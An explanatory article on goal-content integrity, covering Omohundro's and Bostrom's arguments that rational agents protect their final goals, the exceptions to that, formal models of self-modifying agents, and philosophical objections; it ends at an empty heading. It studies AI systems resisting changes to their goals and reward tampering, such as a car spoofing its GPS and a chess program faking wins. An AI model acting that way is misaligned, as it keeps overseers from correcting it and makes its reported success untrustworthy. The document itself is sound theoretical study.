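# When a rational agent would want its own goals changed: exceptions to goal-content integrity

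## The claim that rational agents protect their goals

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unaltered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and argued that agents with very different goals share a reason to preserve them, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal in the future. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already reached much the same conclusion about advanced artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007).

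Both writers allowed for exceptions, situations in which an agent would serve its present goals better by adopting different ones. If such situations are rare, an observer who doesn't know a capable agent's goals can still predict that it will resist changes to them. If they are common, the prediction holds only for agents in particular circumstances, which someone has to identify.

The word "agent" covers people, companies and computer programs. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His description applies whatever the goal is and however the system was built.

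### Goals, utility and a paperclip maker

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, a program that runs a small factory might have only one final goal, which is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The program would also seek wire, electricity and a working press, but only because it needs them to make paperclips. If wire stopped being useful for making paperclips, the program would stop seeking it.

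Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers that outcome. For the paperclip maker, the utility function U might simply be the number of paperclips it has made by the end of the year. In Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, the other ingredient is a set of beliefs, which take the form of probabilities: how the world stands now, and what each action is likely to bring about. To choose, the agent takes each possible action *a*, multiplies the utility of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

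EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This sum is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent in the economists' sense picks the action that maximizes it. Suppose the old press will certainly make 1,000 paperclips this year, while a new press has a 60% chance of making 2,000 and a 40% chance of breaking down and making none. The old press has an expected utility of 1,000 and the new one has 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200, so the program installs the new press. It then uses the result to revise its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

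This procedure does not revise U. Evidence changes the agent's beliefs about presses and may change which press it wants, but it gives the agent no reason to start counting something other than paperclips. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) treats it as a key feature of the model that the agent represents its preferences and beliefs separately and uses them in very different ways.

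To argue that a real system would work like this, Omohundro relies on a theorem that began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and that later economists extended. Roughly, an agent whose choices don't fit any combination of a utility function and probabilities is liable to lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Evolution removes such faults only where some situation exposes them. Omohundro argues that a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for them in advance and repair them.

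This is one of the shakier parts of his case. As *AI prediction case study 5* points out, it assumes that the benefit of becoming harder to exploit outweighs the possible drawbacks, which include conflict with other agents and some loss of what the system values. Bostrom similarly grants that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker. But the argument for goal protection requires only part of the theorem: an agent that has a goal, can foresee some of the effects of its actions, and chooses with that goal in mind.

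### Omohundro's case: the book-lover and the book-burner

Omohundro starts with self-modification, an agent's deliberate change of its own goals, reasoning or physical make-up. Most actions have limited effects, but a change to the agent's own software affects everything it does from then on. If the change makes its algorithms faster or helps it learn, the agent benefits for as long as it runs. If the change also shifts its goals slightly, perhaps by accident, the agent could behave very badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro concludes that such a system will study itself carefully before modifying itself. He also expects it to state its goals explicitly. Its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, and later versions of the system will make further modifications, which will serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

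In the March 2008 talk, Omohundro illustrates the danger with an agent that loves books. A random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent then works against its old goal with all the skill it had as a book-lover. The original agent would have preferred to be switched off. Omohundro therefore concludes that the way to get the most utility is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility".

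A rational agent would resist even a mild, well-meant addition to its goals, not only a complete reversal, because the addition would set back the goals it already has. In a later example, from *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Someone tries to alter the function so that the robot also plays checkers. The robot would still play chess and want to win, but it would resist the change because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

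Omohundro expects rational agents to protect their goals the way people protect anything valuable and easily damaged. In the Singularity Summit talk, he describes systems copying their utility functions and locking the copies in safe places. He calls the tendency to do such things a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. An agent can go against a drive, but it gives something up by doing so.

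### Bostrom's case: two theses and one short argument

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He observes that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He uses more neutral terms and presents the argument within two general theses.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. He also uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the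 ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. Arguments about goal protection usually use "rational" in this same narrow sense.

Even if goals can vary this freely, Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing its final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources. An observer could use the thesis to predict that an agent will look for resources,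 for example, but not how it will do so.

Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity is that an agent is more likely to act in future to realise its present final goals if it still has them then. The agent therefore has a reason now to prevent anyone or anything from altering them.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two versions come to this:

1. The agent has a final goal, and at least part of what it values lies in the future.
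2. What the agent does in the future will depend on the final goals it has then.
3. An agent that still has its present goal will do more to achieve that goal than it would if it had a different one.
4. The agent judges all the options open to it now, including a change of goal, by its present goal.
5. So, other things being equal, the agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goal.
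6. Nothing in these steps depends on what the goal is, so agents with widely different final goals share the reason.

The paperclip maker shows how the steps work. An engineer offers to replace U with U', which counts staples. If the program keeps U, it expects to make 1,200 paperclips this year. If it accepts U', the factory will switch to staples and it expects to make no paperclips. It compares 1,200 with 0 and refuses. The 50,000 staples the factory would have produced don't affect the decision, because U gives staples no value. The example relies on the current-goal test, which says that the agent should judge the offer by U rather than U'. That test needs a separate discussion, as does the objection that rationality leaves an agent free to drop a goal altogether.

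The exceptions arise because the argument holds only "other things being equal". Its steps consider only how an agent's goal affects the world through the agent's later actions. But others may also be able to see the goal and act on what they see, storing it takes up memory, and the agent may have views about which goals it ought to have. If any of these matters enough, the agent can accept every step above and still decide that changing its goal would better serve the goal it has now.

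### Why the argument leaves subgoals alone

Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals. It would fail for subgoals, which intelligent agents change whenever they learn something relevant. If the paperclip maker discovers that aluminium wire yields more paperclips per dollar than steel wire, it will stop buying steel, and it loses nothing because it never valued steel for its own sake. An agent that protected its subgoals as strongly as its final goals would be bad at achieving its final goals.

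The restriction also rules out some apparent counterexamples. People often seem content to let their goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this may often be because they do not know precisely what their final goals are and want their beliefs about those goals to improve as they learn more about themselves. Revising those beliefs does not change the goals themselves. He also argues that an agent that comes to describe the world in new terms may have to rewrite its goal in those terms to keep the goal the same, much as one translates a contract into another language.

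Goal-content integrity is itself an instrumental goal. The paperclip maker protects U because protecting U leads to paperclips. Like steel wire, this protection is only a means of making paperclips, so the agent should give it up whenever doing so leads to more of them. The exceptions therefore follow from the same reasoning that supports the rule.

### Why it may matter more than survival

Bostrom thinks that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. He explains that this sounds backwards to people because most of us value our own survival as an end. An artificial agent might not value survival that way, in which case it would want to survive only so that it could keep working towards its goals.

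The difference is easy to see in software, because a program can move to another machine or copy itself exactly. If someone deletes the paperclip maker while a duplicate is running in another factory, paperclips still get made. If the original instead keeps running, on the same hardware and with all its memories, but with staples as its goal, its continued existence is no help by the standard of U. By the same standard, the deletion was a minor loss. Bostrom imagines populations of programs that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own minds so much that it is hard to tell one individual from the next. In such a "functional soup", it might make more sense to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and continuity of goals would then be a large part of survival.

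Omohundro broadly agrees, calling the utility function the most precious part of a system, but adds that a system with many copies will still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. The wording of the goal also matters. If U counted only the paperclips that one particular machine produced, a duplicate's output would not make up for the loss of that machine.

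### The exceptions each author lists

In the March 2008 talk, Omohundro names three circumstances in which an agent would want to change its utility function. Bostrom lists four in his article and repeats them in chapter 7 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The two lists partly overlap.

| Exception | Omohundro, 2008 talk | Bostrom, 2012 article |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is partly about the agent's own goals | A utility function that refers to itself: for example, utility is the total future time for which the function inside the agent has the value zero | Preferences about own goal content: for example, a final goal of becoming the type of agent that compassion motivates |
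| Storage costs | The function takes up significant storage, and the agent deletes portions it does not expect to use | Storing or processing part of the function costs a lot compared with the chance that the part will ever make a difference |
| Being believed by others | Credible threats: the agent adds a term that values retribution, even at a cost to itself, and reveals it as a deterrent | Social signalling: for example, the agent adopts the honouring of its commitments as a final goal and lets others verify this |
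| Social preferences | Not on the list | Others care what the agent's goals are, and the agent changes them to satisfy or frustrate those others |

Omohundro credits the idea about threats to Carl Shulman, and Bostrom cites later work by Shulman on the same point. In a footnote, Bostrom adds a case for agents that follow evidential decision theory, under which an agent weighs its actions partly as evidence about how the world is. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same. Bostrom notes that the agent could get an equivalent result by acting, at each moment, as if it had the altruistic goal.

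Omohundro says his three cases all arise because a utility function is physically represented in the world, where it can take up space or be noticed by others. He calls the self-referring function "very obscure" and probably not something anyone would want to build, and the storage case "not so likely"; only the threats strike him as more interesting. Five years later he still writes of "a few rare and artificial situations". But the same passage describes a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, defeated military systems that accept altered goals to avoid destruction, and criminal systems that agree to rehabilitation to stay out of prison. Poverty, defeat and punishment are hardly artificial, and any world with several powerful agents is likely to contain some of each. Bostrom says only that an agent may change its goals when one of his four factors is significant,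 and does not claim that this is rare.

In economics, an agent is time-inconsistent if its ranking of fixed future options changes merely because time passes. Time inconsistency is in neither list in the table, and it raises a different kind of problem, because such an agent can expect to disagree with its later self even if nobody tampers with its goals.

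## How an agent should judge a change to its own goals

An agent considering a new goal could judge the change by its current goal or by the new one, and the two standards often lead to opposite conclusions. The argument for goal protection and the exceptions to it both use the current goal as the standard.

### The current-goal test

Under the current-goal test, an agent with utility function U should adopt U' only if

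E[U | adopt U'] > E[U | keep U]

To work out the left side, the agent predicts what would happen if it changed its goal, including everything it would later do to pursue U', and scores the result by U. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) hold, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as measured by its current one.

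They illustrate the test with a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. It rejects the switch for the same reason the program in the earlier example rejected staples. Even a compromise goal can fail the test. Suppose the wire will make either 1,200 paperclips or 3,000 thumbtacks, and U' gives half a point for each paperclip or thumbtack. After the change, the paperclip maker could earn 600 points from paperclips or 1,500 from thumbtacks, so it would use all its wire for thumbtacks. That scores 0 by U, whereas keeping U scores 1,200.

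Miller and colleagues score by U because the agent has not changed its goal yet and has nothing else to judge by. Comparing its success by U' after the change with its success by U now would also lead to absurd results. The agent could always make the change look like an improvement by picking a U' that gives every outcome an enormous score. Doubling every number in U' could also reverse the agent's decision, even though the preferences U' describes would stay the same.

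The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. As Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its current one.

### Why not keep the goal and change the behaviour?

Miller and colleagues then raise a puzzle that seems to show that no change of goal could pass. Let π be the best behaviour by the standard of U, and π' the best by the standard of U'. If adopting U' would lead to more paperclips, π' must produce more paperclips than π. But π is by definition the behaviour that produces the most, and if π' did produce more, the agent could behave that way and keep U.

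They answer that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing U, the agent's utility function. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot the agent and then destroy everything that has high value under U, unless the agent adopts the goal he demands. The agent can't satisfy him by acting as if it had the new goal, because he checks the goal itself.

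A little notation shows what the puzzle takes for granted. Let E[U | π, G] be the expected utility, by U, when the agent behaves according to π and has goal G. If an agent that keeps U can choose any behaviour, it can choose π', so it can achieve at least E[U | π', U]. Adopting U' can improve on that only if

E[U | π', U'] > E[U | π', U]

The test compares the same behaviour under two different goals, so a change of goal can pass in only two ways. Either having U' instead of U makes a difference in itself, or an agent that keeps U would not actually carry out π'. Neither happens in an ordinary factory, because four assumptions hold. Each kind of exception arises when one of these assumptions fails.

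| Assumption | How it fails | Kind of exception |
|---|---|---|
| A goal affects the world only through the agent's choices | Others can tell what the goal is and respond to it | Promises, threats, payments and agreements |
| Having a goal costs nothing | The goal takes up memory, computing time or other resources | Storage and holding costs |
| U does not mention the agent's goals | The agent values having certain goals for their own sake | Preferences about one's own preferences |
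| The later self will rank options as the present self does | The later self will abandon the plan | Time inconsistency |

The villain's scanner makes a goal matter apart from its owner's choices, and so does a supplier who sells wire to a program only if he can see that it values keeping its word. A goal can also cost money to store. Two programs may run the press in exactly the same way, but if one needs a second computer to hold its utility function, it will have less money for wire. If U gives points for *wanting* to be kind, an agent cannot earn them by kind acts alone. And a person who plans to get up early, but will prefer to stay in bed when the alarm rings, cannot both keep his preferences and get up early.

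Miller and colleagues think a change of goal will usually pass the test only if the agent cares how others will interact with it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that rapidly became the most powerful being in the universe would therefore probably keep its goals. They also allow for changes that save storage and for agents that get utility directly from changing. But their conditions leave out an agent whose preferences shift over time, which could have reason to change them even if it were completely alone.

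Passing the test at every step does not guarantee a good result by the original goal, either. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while agreement would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 100 by the shared goal and agreement scores 150, so both agents adopt the third agent's goal, and the former paperclip maximizer now works to eliminate paperclips.

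Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent should have protected itself when it first changed its goal, by writing into the new goal a heavy penalty for any later change that would be worse by the old goal. But an ally has less reason to trust the new goal if the agent's old goals still control when it can change again.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An agent might be highly intelligent and still not use the current-goal test. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* to find out when it holds. At each time step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A second version of the model lets the agent rewrite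 its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. In both versions the agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do.

They compare three agents that value the future differently. In the table, uₜ is the agent's utility function at the current step, t, and the sum runs over all steps k from t onwards.

| Agent | What it adds up | Whose choices it predicts | What it does |
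|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁: each step scored by the utility function it will have then | Its present policy's, though the result is the same either way | Adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ: each step scored by its present utility function | Its present policy's, whatever changes it makes | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ: each step scored by its present utility function | Its modified policy's | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

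Everitt and colleagues illustrate the differences with a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it reset its utility function to 1 for every outcome by typing a command. They prove that this kind of change is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because every later step then scores 1 and the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, whether or not the program wins another game. They warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to keep receiving this score, and could be hard to stop.

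An ignorant agent expects to go on playing good chess whatever it does to its code, so it values typing the command and not typing it equally, and might type it by accident. A realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well if it typed the command, so it doesn't.

According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every policy it later gives itself will also choose optimally by that function, in any situation its own choices lead to. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. Hibbard had proved a weaker result for agents that change themselves only if the change strictly increases their expected utility. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

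Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the original utility function and define a realistic agent as one that maximizes it. Comparing the three agents is more informative. It shows that to protect its goal, an agent must foresee how it will behave after a change and judge that behaviour by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic pattern with reinforcement learning, a common way of building AI systems that maximize a numerical reward, so they do not take either condition for granted.

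The theorem also excludes most of the exceptions by assumption. Everitt and colleagues require "modification independence": neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will perceive next may depend on the changes it makes to itself. The case of the villain with the scanner violates this assumption, because what the villain does next depends on whether the agent has changed U. In 2016 they described the requirement on beliefs as mainly technical, but *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) splits modification independence into three assumptions and describes real ways in which these could fail. For instance, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

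Realistic agents in the 2016 model also never make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that sometimes choose an action worth slightly less than the best one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a change that ruins everything from step 67 onwards destroys up to 10 units of value as measured at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, as measured at step 1. An agent that makes errors of up to 0.01 may therefore accept the change at step 1. In general, with an error of ε, the worst-case loss after *t* steps grows as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ until all value is lost. If the agent instead optimizes perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 0.2 and doesn't grow.

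These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would drift this far. The drift is also not an exception to goal protection, since the agent gains nothing as measured by U. But it means an observer could see a capable agent's goals change even if all four assumptions in the earlier table hold.

### Learning, translating and tampering

An agent can appear to change its goal without doing so. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants X if a certain conjecture about prime numbers is false and Y if it is true. If the agent proves the conjecture, it will start to pursue Y because its original goal, U, covered both possibilities, though an onlooker might think it had acquired a new goal. The agent has no reason to rewrite U, except perhaps to save the memory that the part about X takes up.

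The same distinction matters for systems that learn what people want. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. By their analysis, an agent that treats the initial function as its goal and foresees the correction will avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent whose goal is whatever the user intends will go to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusts the user's correction. It learns that it should collect diamonds, but its goal doesn't change.

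So a designer who wants a system to keep learning has to be careful about how it learns. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The ignorant pattern has an advantage here because an agent that ignores how a correction will affect its later behaviour has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

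Bostrom gives a human example of a real change in goals, rather than the discovery of something a person valued all along. Someone who decides to have a child may not particularly like children, but may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may want to become a person who cares about someone else in this way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the change with them. Either motive would let the decision pass the current-goal test.

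An agent may also have to restate its goal because its model of the world has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function U may no longer assign a number to anything in its model. The agent can't apply the current-goal test to its options until it has translated U into the terms of the new model.

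De Blanc constructs a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent then scores a new state *s* by the old state it corresponds to, so its translated goal is U(φ(*s*)). To find φ, he searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the old ends matched the new ends, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to the two old inner places. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

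This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give 1 to the fourth of the five places and about a half to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether that is the same goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. When the old and new models match closely, an agent can translate its goal without changing it, but as the models diverge, it becomes harder to tell translating the goal from changing it.

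Tampering with a reward signal, often called wireheading, looks more like a real exception. Suppose an agent has a counter in its memory that measures progress on X, and the agent discovers it can raise the count directly. Miller and colleagues reply that the agent's final goal was always to maximize the number in the counter, and that it promoted X only until it found an easier way to do that.

This reply could become circular, since one could explain away any change of goal by claiming that observers had misidentified the original one. The 2016 paper's classification of agents suggests a way to check. Tampering serves the agent's existing goal if the agent already scores its plans by what the counter will show, but it fails the current-goal test if the agent scores them by its present estimate of X.

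An agent might also leave its reward function alone and give it false information. In the 2019 paper's example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out. A chess program that won't reset its utility function might still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

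An agent's goal can change without the agent choosing to change it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard proposes a system that periodically redefines its utility function as human values evolve, whether or not the new function scores better under the old one. He notes that the proof that utility maximizers won't choose to change their goals does not apply, because the redefinition is part of the agent's design.

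### Petersen's argument about complex goals

The current-goal test requires a U definite enough to score the options. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that no one could program a complex goal in that much detail. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the program has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. He concludes that a highly intelligent system would have to learn any complex final goal.

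Learning a final goal seems impossible. If an agent revises its goal for a reason, the goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard was the real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot influence an agent's goals unless the agent already has some other goal.

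Petersen proposes that an agent use coherence to make a vague goal more specific, by finding the version that fits best with its beliefs and its other goals. He thinks this standard has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. He then argues that coherence extends over time, and supports this with Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity. A program that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it will see no sharp line between itself and its designers either, since they gave it its purpose. It would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips and would make useful ones. Its designers' goals connect with other people's, so it would eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen says plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

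Vague goals limit the current-goal test. Let U₁ count all paperclips and U₂ count only those that someone can use. A plan that turns every paper mill into clips might score a million by U₁ and 0 by U₂. If nothing about the agent settles which function it has, there is no single U to put into the inequality.

The agent may not need to change its final goal to make progress. Petersen's main model of learning is a design, based on work by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent considers many candidate utility functions. A "value criterion" determines how likely each is to be the right one, and the agent maximizes their probability-weighted average, p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …. New evidence might shift nearly all the weight from U₁ to U₂ and completely change what the agent does, but the value criterion stays fixed. By the reasoning of Hume's dilemma, satisfying that criterion was the final goal all along. Petersen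 concedes that the design mostly shifts the problem to specifying the criterion.

Coherence alone won't make the agent ethical either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. His argument therefore depends heavily on the step back from the agent to its designers, which he describes as his own addition to Bostrom's premises. That step is weak because an agent has an instrumental reason to pass its goals on to its successors, who will then produce more of what it values, but no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. The designers' intentions would matter to an agent that was unsure what its goal was and took them as evidence, but an agent with a clear goal could understand exactly what its designers wanted and ignore it.

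Petersen also concedes that his argument might not apply to simple goals, because someone might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the system would have nothing left to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues more broadly that a general AI may well come to modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops, and that the usual reasons for denying this rest on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals. Advocates of the current-goal test can agree if the AI is only learning what its goal is or translating it into new terms, but not if he means that an agent could fully understand its goal and still rationally give it up.

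## Whether rationality forbids dropping a goal

Most goal changes are bad by the standard of U, so they fail the current-goal test. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that makes such a change need not be instrumentally irrational, while granting that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. If this is right, an agent could be perfectly rational in Bostrom's sense and still drop its final goal for no reason.

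### The timing problem

Their argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines its subject in roughly the same way as means-rationality. A woman who devotes her life to collecting bottle tops and plans her trips well is means-rational, whether or not collecting them is worthwhile. If she decides that it isn't worth devoting her life to and takes up medicine, she is exercising ends-rationality.

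An ends-rational agent could obviously change its final goals, because it might find good reasons against them. But Bostrom can't assume that intelligent agents are ends-rational, because his orthogonality thesis leaves their final goals almost unconstrained. The case for goal protection therefore has only means-rationality to draw on. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. The claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals is a claim about means-rationality.
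2. An agent violates means-rationality only if, at some time, it fails to take a required means to a goal it has at that time.
3. Until an agent abandons a goal, it can take every means that the goal requires.
4. Once it has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer one it has, so neglecting the means to it violates nothing.
5. So an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality at any time.

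In a slightly simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half done. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never means-irrational, because she worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

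As Southan and colleagues point out, the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to hold whether or not there are moral truths, so its defenders can't use moral reasons to show that dropping a goal is irrational. Gandhi would surely refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but he has a moral reason to refuse, because he believes that killing is wrong. Cases like his may be why some people feel that there must be something wrong with dropping a goal. The thesis's defenders can't rely on the agent's welfare either. Giving up a cherished project may leave a person worse off, but the thesis is also meant to cover machines that have no welfare to lose.

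### Wide and narrow scope

Premise 2 depends on what exactly the requirement to take the means to one's ends demands, and philosophers disagree about that. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, starts with someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line to do so, but doesn't intend to stand in line. Something has gone wrong here even if she has no good reason to ride. The two main accounts of what it is put the word "ought" in different places:

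- **Narrow scope:** if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** you ought to [intend the means, if you intend the end and believe the means necessary].

On the narrow-scope account, the woman ought to stand in line. Way objects that perhaps she ought not to be at the fair at all, in which case it's false that she ought to queue there. Saying only that she has *a* reason to queue is too weak, because people have some reason to do all sorts of things and are not at fault for leaving most of them undone. The wide-scope account avoids both problems because it rules out only the combination of intending to ride and not intending to queue. She can escape that combination by joining the line or giving up the ride.

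The wide-scope account fits Southan and colleagues' view well, since it makes dropping a goal one of two acceptable ways to be coherent. The narrow-scope account fits it less well, but that account also applies only to people who have the goal. Someone who drops the goal doesn't violate the requirement, just as someone who resigns from a club in December doesn't break a rule that members must pay a fee every January.

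Marian's case is harder for them. The two accounts disagree about how to escape the incoherent combination but agree about what it is, and Marian seems to be in it on the first day. She intends to paint the wall, believes that she must press the button to do so, and doesn't intend to press it. On the wide-scope account, she would satisfy the requirement if she gave up her goal immediately, before deciding about the button. But in the example she keeps the goal for the rest of the day and, while she still has it, decides to let it lapse. Her case looks very much like that of the woman at the fair. Neither account excuses Marian unless the requirement somehow doesn't cover keeping a goal as a means.

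### The delay objection

Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the "delay objection". According to the objection, Marian is irrational at the moment on the first day when she decides not to press, because she has the goal then and knows that her choice will prevent her from achieving it.

Southan and colleagues reply that keeping a goal is a special sort of means. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack something it needs. If Marian let the only paint shop close without buying paint, she would be irrational on the first day, even though the bad result came on the second. But they hold that the rule doesn't apply when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. Without paint, she will fail at something she still wants to do, whereas if she no longer has the goal, the wall will stay half blue but she won't have failed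 at anything she wants. A failure caused by abandoning a goal can happen only after the agent has stopped having that goal, so the agent never fails by its own standard.

Critics have answered that the reply wrongly assumes means-irrationality has to involve a failure to achieve a goal. On their view, someone is means-irrational if she doesn't take the means she believes necessary, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose a man intends to catch the ten o'clock train, believes he must leave home by nine, and stays in bed until half past. The train happens to be late and he catches it, but he was still irrational at nine. Another man leaves in good time and misses the train because a bridge has collapsed. He failed without being irrational. If irrationality doesn't depend on failure, it doesn't matter that any failure of Marian's would come too late to count, because her mistake was complete by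 the evening of the first day.

This answer seems right, and the reply has another awkward consequence. Suppose Marian will die overnight unless she takes some medicine. If she dies, she won't have the goal of painting the wall on the second day, so again there will be no time at which she fails by her own standard. By the same reasoning, her goal of painting the wall wouldn't require her to take the medicine. Yet staying alive is about as clear a case of a necessary means as there is. Someone who accepts the reply could conclude that means-rationality doesn't require self-preservation either, which would extend the attack to another of Bostrom's five instrumental goals. But that is a lot to accept in order to defend Marian.

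The delay objection is weaker against an agent that drops a goal directly, without a period of neglecting it while still having it. If the agent deliberates about whether to drop the goal, and still has it while deliberating, critics can point to that moment. If it just stops having the goal, as people sometimes lose interest in a hobby, there may be no decision to criticize. But then it hasn't chosen to change its goal, and Bostrom's argument was about what agents would choose.

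### Which day's values count

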